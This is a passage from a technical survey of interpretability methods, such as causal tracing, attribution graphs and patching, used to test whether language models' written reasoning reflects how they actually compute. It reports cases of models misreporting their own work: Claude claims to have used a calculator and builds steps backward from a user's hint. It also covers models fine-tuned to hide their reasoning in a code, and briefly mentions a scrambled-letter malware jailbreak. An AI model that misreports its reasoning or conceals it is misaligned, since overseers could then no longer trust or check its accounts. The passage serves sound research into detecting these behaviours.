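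A correct answer can also come from a guess or a shortcut. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) point out in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* that a model can complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because it has stored her birthplace or because her name sounds Swedish. They collected examples of four situations and traced each situation separately. The table gives their results for GPT-2 XL.

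| Situation | How the researchers chose examples | Where restoring MLP outputs mattered most |
|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | Correct and consistent answers about well-known subjects, with no sign of a shortcut | Middle layers at the last subject token |
| Heuristics | Consistent answers about invented subjects that fit a known shortcut | No decisive position |
| Guesswork | Answers of the right type that change when the prompt is reworded | Late layers at the last token of the prompt |
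| Generic text | Wikipedia sentences that don't continue with a name or number | Late layers at the last token of the prompt |

Averaging hides these differences. When Saynova and colleagues mixed 330 cases of recall, 340 of heuristics and 330 of guesswork, the average trace showed the familiar peak at the last subject token, although 67% of the cases were not recall. They suggest that recall may dominate the average because the model is more confident in those answers. A peak in the average therefore doesn't show that most of the answers came from memory.

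The facts used in earlier work may contain such a mixture. Of 1,209 statements from the widely used CounterFact dataset that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, 510 showed signs of a possible shortcut and 365 were about subjects so obscure that the model had probably not memorised the fact.

Blocking attention gave further evidence that the situations differ. When the researchers stopped the last position from attending to the subject, the probability of the answer fell by up to about 80% for recall, 40% for guesswork and 7% for generic text, but hardly at all for heuristics. This is surprising for shortcuts based on a name, because the model has to read the name somewhere. However, the examples also included shortcuts that depend only on the wording. For instance, a model might answer "London" after "was born in" whoever the subject is.

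A small classifier that received only the traces identified the right situation in 72% to 78% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 25% for guessing. Part of this success may come from the dataset. The heuristics examples used invented subjects and the recall examples used real ones, so the classifier could have learned to recognise unfamiliar names. The researchers also found that some doubtful examples had passed their filters. Because the classifier got about a quarter of cases wrong even on this dataset, an experimenter should treat the pattern of a single trace as a hypothesis to test by intervention.

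### Attribution graphs

Patching the whole state at "Indium" can't separate the things it encodes, but attribution graphs break a computation into smaller parts that people can name. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build one in five steps:

1. They train a second network, called a transcoder, to predict the outputs of the model's MLP layers from their inputs. It does so with features like those of a sparse autoencoder, which people name after the texts that activate them, for example "Texas".
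2. They substitute the transcoder for the MLP layers, which gives them a replacement model.
3. For the prompt they want to study, they add error terms that make up the difference between the transcoder's outputs and the real ones. They also fix the attention weights at their original values. On this prompt, the replacement model then produces exactly the same output as the original.
4. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. They keep only the most important features and links.
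5. They group related features by hand, and test the resulting account by changing those features in the original model.

Fixing the attention weights makes the contributions simple to calculate. If $a_s$ is the activity of feature $s$ and $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of its connection to feature $t$, then

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t},\qquad h_t=\sum_s A_{s\to t},$$

where $A_{s\to t}$ is the link drawn in the graph and $h_t$ is the total input to feature $t$. The sum also includes contributions from input tokens and error terms.

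Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a transcoder with 30 million features. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to produce the answer. The graph also has a direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin". To test the two-step route through "Texas", the researchers suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features found using a prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento", as expected if it uses the two-step route.

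The same method can confirm a post-hoc explanation. The researchers described a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and upper abdominal pain, and asked Claude which other symptom to check for. Claude suggested visual disturbances and then explained that the case pointed to preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The prompt didn't mention this condition, but features for it were active before Claude answered. When the researchers suppressed them, Claude suggested asking about decreased appetite instead, which fits a disorder of the gallbladder or bile ducts. The diagnosis in the explanation had therefore influenced the answer.

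The researchers couldn't tell whether some other explanations were accurate. When a patient had signs of heart failure, for example, Claude suggested asking about chest pain and said one reason was that it can indicate an immediately life-threatening condition. The graph didn't show whether Claude's knowledge of that danger had influenced its choice.

### Four calculations by Claude

Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to compare Claude's account of a calculation with the features behind its result in four cases.

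| Problem | Claude's account | Computation in the graph | Error in the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 + 59 | Added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens | A rough sum and an exact last digit, in parallel | Misreport |
| Square root of 0.64 | Took the square root of 64 | The same step | None found |
| Cosine of 23,423 | Used a calculator | No calculation found | Misreport |
| Cosine of 23,423, with a hint | Worked out the cosine as an intermediate value | Divided the hinted answer by 5 | Rationalization |

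Claude adds 36 and 59 along a rough path and an exact path. On the rough path, a feature for adding a number near 57 activates a feature for adding numbers near 36 and 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92. On the exact path, features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 activate a feature for sums ending in 5. Claude's account is partly right, because the exact path does combine the 6 and the 9, but the researchers found no carried 1.

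The feature for adding 6 and 9 also affects Claude's output in other texts. When Claude completed a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it used this feature to predict the year 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998, as expected.

These experiments explain how the model produced the number 95, but not why it gave a false explanation of how it did so. The researchers built their graph for the answer. To find the source of the false explanation, they would have to trace a token in it, such as "carried".

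The researchers asked Claude for the square root of 0.64 and varied the answer that the user suggested, to check that Claude's result didn't come from the hint. Claude sometimes second-guessed itself, but it always calculated the square root of 64 as 8 and reached the correct answer.

When asked for a cosine without a hint, Claude wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have, so its account is false whatever the graph contains. Its answer may still not have been a blind guess, because Claude could have favoured digits that are common among cosines without the graph showing it. Lindsey and colleagues call Claude's behaviour here "bullshitting" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, making something up without regard for whether it is true.

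In the cosine problem with a hint, Claude had to multiply the cosine by 5, and the user claimed to have worked out the answer as 4. In the graph, features for the hinted 4 and the coming multiplication by 5 activate a feature for dividing 4 by 5, which leads Claude to write 0.8 as the cosine. Suppressing these features made Claude less likely to write 0.8.

Changing the hint gave stronger evidence because it didn't rely on the replacement model. Claude's reasoning ended at whatever answer the user suggested. Checking the number would not have exposed this, because the cosine of 23,423 radians is about 0.755, which rounds to 0.8.

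The graph shows where the intermediate value came from, but not how Claude then reached its final answer. Claude may have copied the 4 from the hint, or it may have multiplied its own 0.8 by 5. If it multiplied, the written value was a mediating step even though Claude had chosen it to fit the hint. A text-editing or patching test on 0.8 could distinguish these two possibilities. In the question about the metals, "20" could likewise be a made-up figure that the model went on to use.

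### Predicting wrong steps from the graph

None of Claude's four accounts correctly reports a wrong computation. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, studied wrong reasoning steps in Llama 3.1 8B. They built an attribution graph for each step the model wrote and summarised the graph in numbers, such as how many features were active, how strongly, and how densely they were linked. They trained a classifier to predict from these numbers whether the step was wrong.

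The problems were true/false expressions, arithmetic expressions and school mathematics questions from GSM8K. The table gives the classifier's AUC in percent, where random guessing scores 50. The comparison methods used the model's output probabilities or its internal states.

| Test problems | Wrong steps | Best comparison method | Trained on the same task | Trained on true/false | Trained on arithmetic | Trained on GSM8K | Trained on all three |
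|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True/false | 0.2% | 58.8 | **75.9** | – | 61.6 | 45.8 | 65.2 |
| Arithmetic | 1.2% | 76.5 | **92.5** | 69.6 | – | 55.1 | 90.5 |
| GSM8K | 6.6% | 62.6 | 70.2 | 44.4 | 57.0 | – | **70.6** |

The classifier beat every comparison method when the researchers trained and tested it on the same task. When they trained it on a single other task, it did worse than the best comparison method in five of six cases, and twice it did worse than random guessing. Training on all three tasks recovered much of the loss. An experimenter would therefore need labelled examples of the task being studied, and these results provide no evidence of a general sign of faulty reasoning.

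Even the classifier with the best result would produce many false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 95% of wrong arithmetic steps, it also flagged 37% of the correct ones. Only 1.2% of steps were wrong. In 10,000 steps, it would therefore catch about 114 of 120 errors and flag roughly 3,660 correct steps, so about 3% of the steps it flagged would be wrong.

The classifier may detect difficult steps as well as faulty computations. When Zhao and colleagues built the graph before the model had written the step, the AUC was still 86% for arithmetic and was unchanged for GSM8K. They normally build the graph from the last token of a finished step, where the model is predicting what to write next. Neither graph necessarily covers the token where the model made its mistake.

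The labels also limit what the classifier can find, because they record whether a step is correct, not whether it is faithful. Claude's account of 36 + 59 would pass, since each written step is correct arithmetic. For GSM8K, the labels came from another language model. On a sample of the other two tasks, that model agreed with people on 84.1% of steps, though most disagreements were about steps that followed an earlier error, and the researchers later removed those steps.

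Zhao and colleagues also repaired the error in two examples. In one, Llama had to calculate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It added 5 and 9 to get 14, but then multiplied 7 by 14 before adding the last 7, and answered 105. The researchers found an unusually active feature for multiplication in the last layer and set it to zero. The model then added 7 to 14, multiplied the result by 7 and got the correct answer, 147.

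The other expression was −(5 + 4 × 9). The model correctly reached 41 but then subtracted it from −1 and answered −42. When the researchers amplified a multiplication feature, the model multiplied 41 by −1 and answered −41.

Both interventions changed the explanation and the answer together, as the researchers had predicted. This suggests that the original texts correctly described a wrong procedure. However, a feature in the last layer can influence only the next token, so suppressing it makes the model less likely to write "Multiply" but doesn't show why the model favoured multiplication. The cause could lie earlier, for example in how the model processed the brackets. To look for it, an experimenter would have to trace the links back from the multiplication feature and intervene on earlier features.

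Zhao and colleagues present these repairs as a proof of concept, and two examples can't show how often such repairs work. A larger test should also suppress equally active but unrelated features, and check whether suppressing the multiplication feature makes the model fail problems it would otherwise solve.

### What an attribution graph can miss

An error term contributes to later features, but the graph can't show where it came from or what it represents. In one example graph from Ameisen and colleagues, named features accounted for 80% of the input to the important parts of the graph, or 61% by a stricter measure that counts only complete explanations from prompt to output. Error terms can make up much more of the graph when the text is unusual. When the researchers used scrambled letters to ask Claude for malware, nearly everything in the graph at the scrambled words was an error term,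 and they couldn't trace what had led Claude to refuse.

Because the researchers fix the attention weights, a graph shows what information moved between positions but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. Claude correctly answers B, but the graph shows little beyond the fact that B was the letter next to the correct option. The researchers investigated separately and found three features that mark the correct option. Interventions showed that these features were crucial to the answer.

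A graph of answer B to the question about gallium and indium would probably have the same gap. It might show that the model copied the letter from the options or from the expert's line, but not whether the melting points or the recommendation made it attend there. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) address this in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* by explaining attention weights through interactions between features and adding them to the graph. According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, a team at Fudan University has also built replacement models that cover attention, and people can now generate such graphs for Qwen3-1.7B.

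The replacement model can compute its output differently from the original model, even when error terms make the outputs match. Without error terms, the largest replacement for an 18-layer test model predicted the same next token as the original in only 50% of cases, though the researchers had excluded the easiest ones. To check the mechanism, Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence of one feature on another in the graph with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. Predictions were reasonably good for effects a few layers later but much worse for effects many layers later.

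This is why the interventions in the original model matter, but they are often coarse. The researchers usually change a whole group of features, sometimes by setting them to a negative multiple of their original activity. They also typically try several layers and use the one with the largest effect, which makes success more likely. Choosing the layer and strength on some prompts and testing them on others would be a fairer check.

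**Single prompts and hand analysis.** Each graph covers one output on one prompt, and even a reduced graph often has hundreds of features and tens of thousands of links. People have to name and group the features and decide which paths matter. They can make mistakes even in arithmetic, where the correct label is easy to check. Working from example texts alone, the researchers at first thought a feature for adding 6 and 9 was for sums ending in 5. The researchers also had a clear idea of what they would find in Claude's calculations, but someone investigating an unfamiliar error may not.

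A graph normally includes only active features, but an error can arise because a feature is inactive. Claude has "can't answer" features that are on by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude replied that it couldn't find a record of him. When Lindsey and colleagues activated the features for known names and answers, it named a seemingly random sport. If a model invents a melting point for indium, something similar may have happened, but the suppressed features would be missing from the graph of "20". To find them, the experimenter has to compare the prompt with one about a metal the model doesn't know and look for features active in only one.

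## When a trace gives the wrong answer

A causal trace can be wrong about how a model normally produces an answer, such as the "20" in "Indium melts at 20 °C", even when the code has no bugs and the experimenter has run the usual controls. The method assumes that the rest of the model keeps working as before when a state is patched. But the model may then get its answer from somewhere else, which makes a state it normally uses look unimportant. A patch can also open a route that the model normally leaves unused, making an unimportant state look decisive.

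### When an edit changes how the model computes

In *Schrödinger’s CoT* (2026), Kang, Musker and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B add three-digit numbers, a task it may be able to do with or without written steps. They took the format in which the model tends to write its reasoning and generated 256 chains of thought that differed only in the numbers. For 213 + 345, such a chain would contain these steps:

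213 + 300 = 513, 513 + 40 = 553, 553 + 5 = 558. So the sum is 558.

The researchers changed one number that a step uses and checked whether the next number changed to match. For instance, if the second "513" becomes "613", the model should write 653 instead of 553. Across five steps, the model wrote the predicted number 39.3% of the time on average. Even when it only had to copy the sum after "So the sum is", it copied the altered number about half the time.

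Kang and colleagues conclude that in at least half of these cases, the model had already determined its answer independently of the written reasoning. This doesn't follow from the result, because "553 + 5" is still in the text and the model could have added the numbers again.

Another of their tests shows that a single edit can mislead. The number 513 appears twice before the model writes 553, once as a result and once as the start of the next step.

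| Number changed to 613 | Model writes the predicted 653 |
|---|---|
| First 513 only | 9.4% |
| Second 513 only | 21.1% |
| Both | 100% |

When the two copies agreed, the model always followed them, although 213 + 300 is not 613. Similarly, the final answer never changed when the researchers altered only the last written copy of the sum, but it changed in 99.2% of cases when they altered the last two. An experimenter who edited one number at a time would have concluded that the model mostly ignores its reasoning.

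Kang and colleagues think that when the copies disagree, the model mostly works out the intermediate sum from the numbers in the question. This shows that the model can use those numbers when the copies disagree, but not that it does so when they agree.

In a second experiment, the researchers introduced an error at one of 12 positions and let the model write the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled all 3,072 resulting chains, and two people labelled 60 of them.

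| Category | What the model does after the error | Human labels | Claude's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | Openly points out the error and fixes it | 73.3% | 66.6% |
| Follow-through | Carries the error through to a wrong sum | 3.3% | 11.7% |
| Recovery | Adds an unnecessary step that leads back to the correct sum | 10.0% | 15.7% |
| Override | Reasons with the error, then gives the correct sum anyway | 13.3% | 6.0% |

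Kang and colleagues count the last two categories as justification, because the text visibly shifts towards an answer that it doesn't support. Corrections are ambiguous, because two different processes could produce the same text. The model may have detected the arithmetic error in the step, which would be real checking. Or it may have detected that the step no longer led to a sum it already had, and then written a correction to get back to that sum.

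The human sample also covers only five additions, repeated with an error at each of the 12 positions in turn, so the percentages are less certain than they would be with 60 independent chains.

A text-editing test that checks only the final answer would miss these differences. The model still reached the correct sum in 58 of the 60 chains. The test would class all 58 as cases where the model ignored the edited step, even though the model openly responded to that step in 44 of them.

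The researchers next replaced the internal state at the second "513" without changing the word itself. The new state came from a run on a different addition, such as 213 + 445, where the correct intermediate sum is 613. Patches in layers 5 to 19 mostly produced the predicted number, while patches in earlier or later layers mostly left the original number unchanged.

Late patches probably fail because the model has already moved the information to other positions, as in other traces. Early patches also fail, which is more surprising. Kang and colleagues suggest that the early layers compare a number with the rest of the chain and mark it if it doesn't fit. A state patched in before that comparison would be marked, just as an edited word would. A later patch brings in a state from a run where the number did fit, so it carries no mark. They found a very similar pattern when they patched all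 layers up to a given one instead of that layer alone, which suggests that the mark is in the altered token's own residual stream.

Another possible reason the middle layers work better is that the copied state has by then taken in information from the other addition, so it may support 613 more strongly than the bare number does. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by copying the state from a run in which 613 is also an error. If the patch still worked in the middle layers, the missing mark could not be the reason.

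**Freezing attention.** The last experiment tested whether the model stops attending to an altered number. The researchers recorded attention patterns from 20 other additions, with and without an edited step. They then forced the model to use those patterns on the 256 original problems while the second "513" was altered.

| Attention during the edited run | Model writes the predicted number |
|---|---|
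| Free to change | 21.1% |
| Taken from other edited runs | 14.7% |
| Taken from clean runs | 73.3% |

(The 73.3% here is unrelated to the share of corrections above.) The middle row is the important control. If freezing attention made the model follow the edit merely by disturbing the model, attention patterns from edited runs should have had a similar effect. They didn't, so the model must attend differently when a number has been altered, and this shift makes it depend less on that number.

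The clean-attention rate is probably closer to what happens in ordinary runs than 21.1% is, but it isn't a direct measurement. Attention patterns from one problem may not suit the states of another. At the step that copies the sum, the model followed the edit less often with either kind of frozen pattern than with free attention, and the researchers suspect that the mismatch disrupted the model at that step.

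Kang and colleagues also tried to remove the supposed mark by subtracting a direction associated with backtracking, which they call a "doubt" vector. This raised the rate from 21.1% to 56.6%, while random vectors of similar size made no meaningful difference. But the average difference between edited and clean states barely pointed in the doubt direction, so they consider it unresolved how the model marks an altered number.

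The layer and attention results above come from one step of one kind of problem. With other prompts, and in a smaller DeepSeek model, most steps followed an edit either nearly always or nearly never. The bias can also be in the opposite direction, as in the lookup questions with invented names, where text edits changed the answer more often than patches did.

An experimenter can check whether the answer stays the same when one number is edited but changes when two matching numbers are, or stays the same when a word is edited but changes with a patch a few layers up. In either case, the low score for the single edit is weak evidence about ordinary runs. In the question about the metals, an experimenter who changes "20" to "157" should therefore also change every later mention of indium's melting point, including any description of it as the lower one.

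### Self-repair

A model can also compensate for damage without any visible contradiction in the text. Kang and colleagues cite Wang and colleagues (2022), who worked out how GPT-2 small completes sentences about John and Mary and found backup heads that can take over from the name mover heads. They also cite McGrath and colleagues (2023), who found more generally that when they disabled one component, later components that were normally inactive began to make up for it.

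Suppose a head adds $d$ to the model's preference for the correct name. When an experimenter damages the head, later components raise their own contributions by $r$ in total. The measured drop is then

$$\text{drop}=d-r.$$

If $d$ is 3.0 and $r$ is 2.8, the preference falls by only 0.2, so the head looks almost irrelevant even though it supplied 3.0 in the normal run. This differs from ordinary redundancy, in which both components supply the answer in the normal run. Here the second component starts contributing only because the experimenter damaged the first, so the normal run may show no sign of it.

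The experimenter can detect self-repair by recording what the later components contribute in both runs, since their contributions should rise after the damage. Holding those components at their clean values while damaging the head should then produce the full drop of 3.0. The experimenter can also damage the head and its backups together, if they know which components are the backups.

An irrelevant component would also have a near-zero effect, so self-repair shouldn't be assumed without evidence. An experimenter who still believes the component matters has to show where the compensation comes from.

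Null results can also come from looking in the wrong place. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) investigated how models carry digits when adding numbers. Neither patching a learned set of directions nor copying short stretches of the residual stream supported a simple account. The paper warns that this doesn't show that information about the carry is absent. Replaying written reasoning from one version of the model in another clearly affected the output, so it would have been wrong to infer from the failed patches that the reasoning had no effect.

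The kind of self-repair Wang and McGrath described normally leaves the output unchanged. Kang and colleagues argue that their case matters more to users, because the model switches between following its written steps and bypassing them, and one wrong digit is enough to trigger the switch.

### Patching a direction that the model doesn't use

A trace can also give a false positive, especially when the experimenter patches a single direction within a state. Researchers may find that direction by training a vector until patching along it changes the answer as intended. Makelov, Lange and Nanda show in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) that such a patch can work even if the model never uses the direction in normal runs.

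The misleading direction is the sum of two parts. The first differs between the two prompts but has no effect on later computation. The second can affect the output but has the same value in both prompts. In normal runs, therefore, neither part makes the outputs differ. Patching along the combined direction uses the difference in the first part to change the second, which then affects the output.

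Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that returns its input unchanged. It has three hidden units, and its output is the sum of their values, each multiplied by a fixed weight. The table shows what happens when the experimenter runs the network on 1 and patches in a value from a run on 5 along the direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
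| Weight | 0 | 2 | 1 | |
| Run on 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Run on 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Run on 1 with the patch | 3 | **2** | 1 | 2 × 2 + 1 = **5** |

The patch gives exactly the same output as the input 5. But the network normally passes its input through unit 3, which the patch doesn't change. The patch works through unit 2, which is 0 in every normal run. Like noise in the input, the patch puts the network into a state that ordinary inputs don't produce.

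MLP layers have many dimensions in which this can happen. In GPT-2 small, each layer calculates 3,072 numbers and compresses them into 768 for the residual stream, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in its internal space have no effect on anything later.

Makelov and colleagues searched for the direction that encodes which of the two names comes first in sentences about John and Mary. They looked in the MLP of layer 8, which earlier work had found to contribute little, and in the residual stream after that layer. The first column of results shows what percentage of the model's preference for the correct name the patch removed on average. A value above 100% means that the preference reversed on average.

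| Patch | Preference removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part that nothing reads | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that the name movers don't read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Replacing the whole MLP layer slightly strengthened the preference, so the model was not getting the order of the names from that layer. The direction inside the layer had a large effect, but most of that effect disappeared when the researchers removed the part of the direction that the rest of the model doesn't use. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks. The researchers also found a stronger direction in the MLP after replacing its weights with random ones, which is hard to explain if such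 directions reflect something the layer has learned.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They think these directions reflect how a network spreads information over many units. Several of them had developed the search method that Makelov and colleagues used.

They mainly argue that the check can reject a sound direction. In the tiny network, unit 3 carries the input. Its direction is $(0,0,1)$, and part of this, $(0,-0.4,0.8)$, has no effect on the output because 2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 = 0. Removing that part leaves $(0,0.4,0.2)$. Patching from 5 into 1 with this remainder gives an output of only 1.8, so the sound direction fails the check.

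That result depends on leaving the shortened vector at its reduced length. A patch along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1. If the experimenter scales the shortened vector up to that length, the hidden units become 1, 1.6 and 1.8 and the output is 5 again. Wu and colleagues state in a footnote that rescaling would make the problem worse, but in this example it does the opposite. However, the misleading direction also passes the rescaled check, because only one direction in this network affects its output. The example therefore can't show how well the check works in an MLP layer with 768 outputs.

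Wu and colleagues also point out that the MLP direction changed only 4.2% of answers, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. They add that the share of preference removed can mislead. A drop in the probability of the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as removing about 50% of the preference, although the model's behaviour would hardly change. This is a fair warning about the measure but a weak objection here, because GPT-2 normally favoured the correct name by about 33 to 1, and removing 46.7% of that preference leaves roughly 6 or 7 to 1.

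Their criticism of a second experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues also found directions that changed a fact the model recalled, such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in, but they trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts. Such a direction may only insert the other answer. In the experiment on names, by contrast, they had tested on new names and sentences.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as using information. Makelov and colleagues concede that the MLP could contain two real signals that cancel each other out, and that their patch separated the two. They consider this unlikely to happen in layer after layer. The dispute matters less than it seems for someone tracing an explanation, because two cancelling signals would have no net effect on the original output.

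The results agree on what to do in practice. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they changed about 70% of answers with a direction in the residual stream and 4% with one in the MLP. An experimenter who finds a "recommended letter" direction should therefore look for it in the residual stream, test it on new questions and patch the whole component for comparison. If the direction works but the whole component doesn't, the patch has probably activated a path that the model didn't use.

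### Why the brightest layer may not be the best one to edit

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose which layers of a model to edit. Their editing method, ROME, slightly changes the weights of one MLP layer so that the model completes a statement with a new answer. Using a trace to choose the layer seems natural, because if the trace shows where the model stores a fact, that should be the place to change it.

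Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this assumption on 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. They traced each fact, restoring five neighbouring MLP layers at a time. Then they edited the same fact at nine different layers, one at a time, and measured success by

$$\text{rewrite score}=\frac{p_{\text{after}}-p_{\text{before}}}{1-p_{\text{before}}},$$

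where $p$ is the probability of the new, false answer. The score is 1 if the edit makes the model certain of it.

If the assumption were right, editing a fact should work better where the trace of that fact is brighter. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between the two was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The researchers also calculated how much of the variation in the rewrite score each piece of information could predict.

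| Information used | Variation predicted |
|---|---|
| Which layer they edited | 94.7% |
| Size of the trace effect at that layer | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

The first row is weaker evidence than it looks, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last. The main thing to predict was whether the edit was in the last layer, which left little for a trace to explain. But the conclusion is also supported by broader tests, in which Hase and colleagues tried four editing methods and five goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. On average, the choice of layer predicted only 58.5% of the variation. That left much more to explain, yet the trace still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

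The trace helped most when the goal was very similar to tracing, which meant making the model give the correct answer even with noise on the subject. Even then, ignoring the trace and choosing an early or middle layer worked better.

Makelov and colleagues offer an explanation. They show that a ROME edit is often nearly equivalent to a change along one direction in an MLP layer, and that the edit's success depends on the part of that direction that nothing later in the model uses. When they removed that part, the rewrite scores fell below 0.001. An edit can therefore activate an unused path in a layer that had no role in recalling the fact. Hase and colleagues suggest more simply that many layers could store a given fact, and some happen to do so.

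These results refute using a trace to pick the best layer to edit. They also undermine the reverse inference, common in earlier work, that a successful edit confirms where a fact was stored. They don't refute using a trace to find where the model carried information in a particular run. Hase and colleagues consider that a different question, and still credit causal tracing with revealing the role of MLP layers at the last token of the subject, where ROME also works better on average than at other tokens. Their evidence comes from short factual prompts and models of up to 6 billion parameters.

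An edit can also succeed on the tested sentence without changing much else. In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* (2024), Niu, Liu and colleagues used ROME to make GPT-2 XL name Rome as the capital of Canada. The edited model still completed "Rome is the capital of" with Italy. After another edit, the model recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for tooth pain. If an experimenter edits away the 20 °C for indium, the model may still give that figure when asked at what temperature indium turns liquid.

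### When the average pattern doesn't hold

Niu and colleagues also repeated the average traces with the original settings. For facts, they again found an early site, where MLP layers matter, and a late site, where attention matters, but MLP layers also had a weaker effect at the late site. Some individual facts showed no clear division, and the researchers conclude that the pattern is less stable than Meng and colleagues had thought.

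They then traced two kinds of grammatical agreement. For agreement between words like "these" and the noun that follows, neither the early MLP site nor the late attention site appeared. For subject-verb agreement, the two sites were less distinct and their order was reversed, with attention having its strongest effect around layer 25 and MLPs between layers 30 and 35.

This doesn't overturn the average for facts, which they reproduced. But a strong late MLP effect in the trace of "20" need not mean that something unusual happened. The experimenter should compare the trace with separate averages for similar outputs and show how much individual traces vary around each average.

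### Failures and controls

| What goes wrong | Evidence | How it shows | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model stops relying on an altered step | Kang and colleagues: 21.1% followed one altered number, 100% followed two matching ones | Single edits fail, but matching edits or middle-layer patches work | Edit every copy; patch at all layers; freeze attention from clean and from edited runs |
| Other components make up for damage | Backup heads in GPT-2 small; compensation by later components | Almost no effect, while later contributions rise | Hold later components at their clean values; damage the backups too |
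| A patch opens an unused path | Makelov and colleagues: 46.7% for a direction, −8% for the whole MLP layer | A direction works, but the whole component doesn't | Patch the whole component; remove the part that nothing reads; search in the residual stream; test on new prompts |
| The experimenter takes a bright layer for the best one to edit | Hase and colleagues: the trace added 0.1 points to the prediction of ROME's success | Edits succeed where the trace is dark | Try edits at several layers and test them on reworded prompts |
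| An average hides different patterns | Niu and colleagues: the two sites blur or disappear for grammar and for some facts | Single traces don't resemble the average | Trace the output in question; average similar cases separately |

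## Whether a trace can tell reasoning from rationalization

The case for using causal tracing to detect rationalization rests on a short argument:

1. An explanation is a rationalization if the reasons it gives did not produce the answer.
2. A trace shows what the answer depends on.
3. A trace can therefore show whether an explanation is a rationalization.

The argument equates a reason with the words that state it. In the question about gallium and indium, the reason for B is that indium melts at a lower temperature. The written reasoning states this as "Indium melts at 20 °C", and an experimenter tracing it patches the internal states at those words. The answer can depend on either the reason or those states without depending on the other.

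### Steps that matter for something they don't say

By the middle layers, attention has added information from earlier positions to the state at "20", and some of it may be about the expert. Suppose an experimenter replaces this state with one from a run in which the expert recommends A and the text gives 157 °C. If the answer changes to A, either the new number or the new recommendation could have caused the change.

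Two other donor runs can separate the effect of the melting point from that of the expert's recommendation. In one, the expert still recommends B but the text gives a melting point of 157. In the other, the expert recommends A but the text still gives 20. If only the state from the second run changes the answer, the answer depends on the step but not on the melting point.

The results of the lookup questions with invented names are ambiguous in a similar way. Copying the state from "Kesto" makes the model answer "Wendal", as predicted, but the model may already have looked up "Wendal" by the time it processed "Kesto", so the state could already contain the answer. An experimenter could check this with a donor prompt in which the sor of Kesto is a third name, "Marn". If the state contains only "Kesto", the model should look it up in its own prompt and still answer "Wendal", but if the state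 contains the result of the lookup, the model should answer "Marn".

In *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) trained models to write reasoning steps that don't mean what they appear to. They fine-tuned copies of OLMo-3-7B-Think on three kinds of puzzle, such as counting the business days between two dates. One copy learned to write its reasoning in a code that replaces numerals and key words. Its answer should depend on the text, but a reader who takes the words in their ordinary sense will misunderstand it. Another copy learned to write about an unrelated puzzle before giving the correct answer. This copy may still need to write some text, because every extra token gives it another round of computation, but what the text says doesn't matter.

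### True accounts that the answer never used

An explanation written after an answer can't affect that answer, but it can still correctly describe how the model reached it. Claude suggested which symptom to ask about before it named preeclampsia, but that diagnosis had already influenced the suggestion.

A chain of thought can describe a model's computation correctly even if the model doesn't use the text to reach its answer. Suppose a model works out 7 × 8 + 6 internally, by way of 56, and then writes "7 × 8 = 56, and 56 + 6 = 62". If an experimenter changes the written 56, the answer stays at 62. To show that the written steps are accurate, the experimenter has to find the internal 56 and change the answer by patching it.

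A bypass therefore doesn't prove that an explanation is false. To prove that, the experimenter has to find what settled the answer and also show that the answer doesn't depend on the stated content anywhere else in the model. Ruling out every such dependence is harder than finding a single one.

Sometimes there is no clear answer to find. If the expert's line and the false melting point would each have been enough for the model to choose B, removing only one of them doesn't change its choice. The first premise doesn't determine whether the explanation is a rationalization in such a case.

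### The four combinations

Whether the answer depends on the written step and whether the stated content helped produce the answer are separate questions, which gives four combinations.

| Answer depends on the written step | Stated content helped produce the answer | Example | Tests that can show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Qwen3-4B writes the result of one lookup and uses it for the next | Patches that change only the stated content and have a predicted result |
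| Yes | No | A model reasons in a code whose words have lost their usual meaning | Paraphrasing the step; donor runs that change the content and the context separately |
| No | Yes | Claude names a diagnosis after an answer that the diagnosis had influenced | Suppressing or patching the internal representation of the content |
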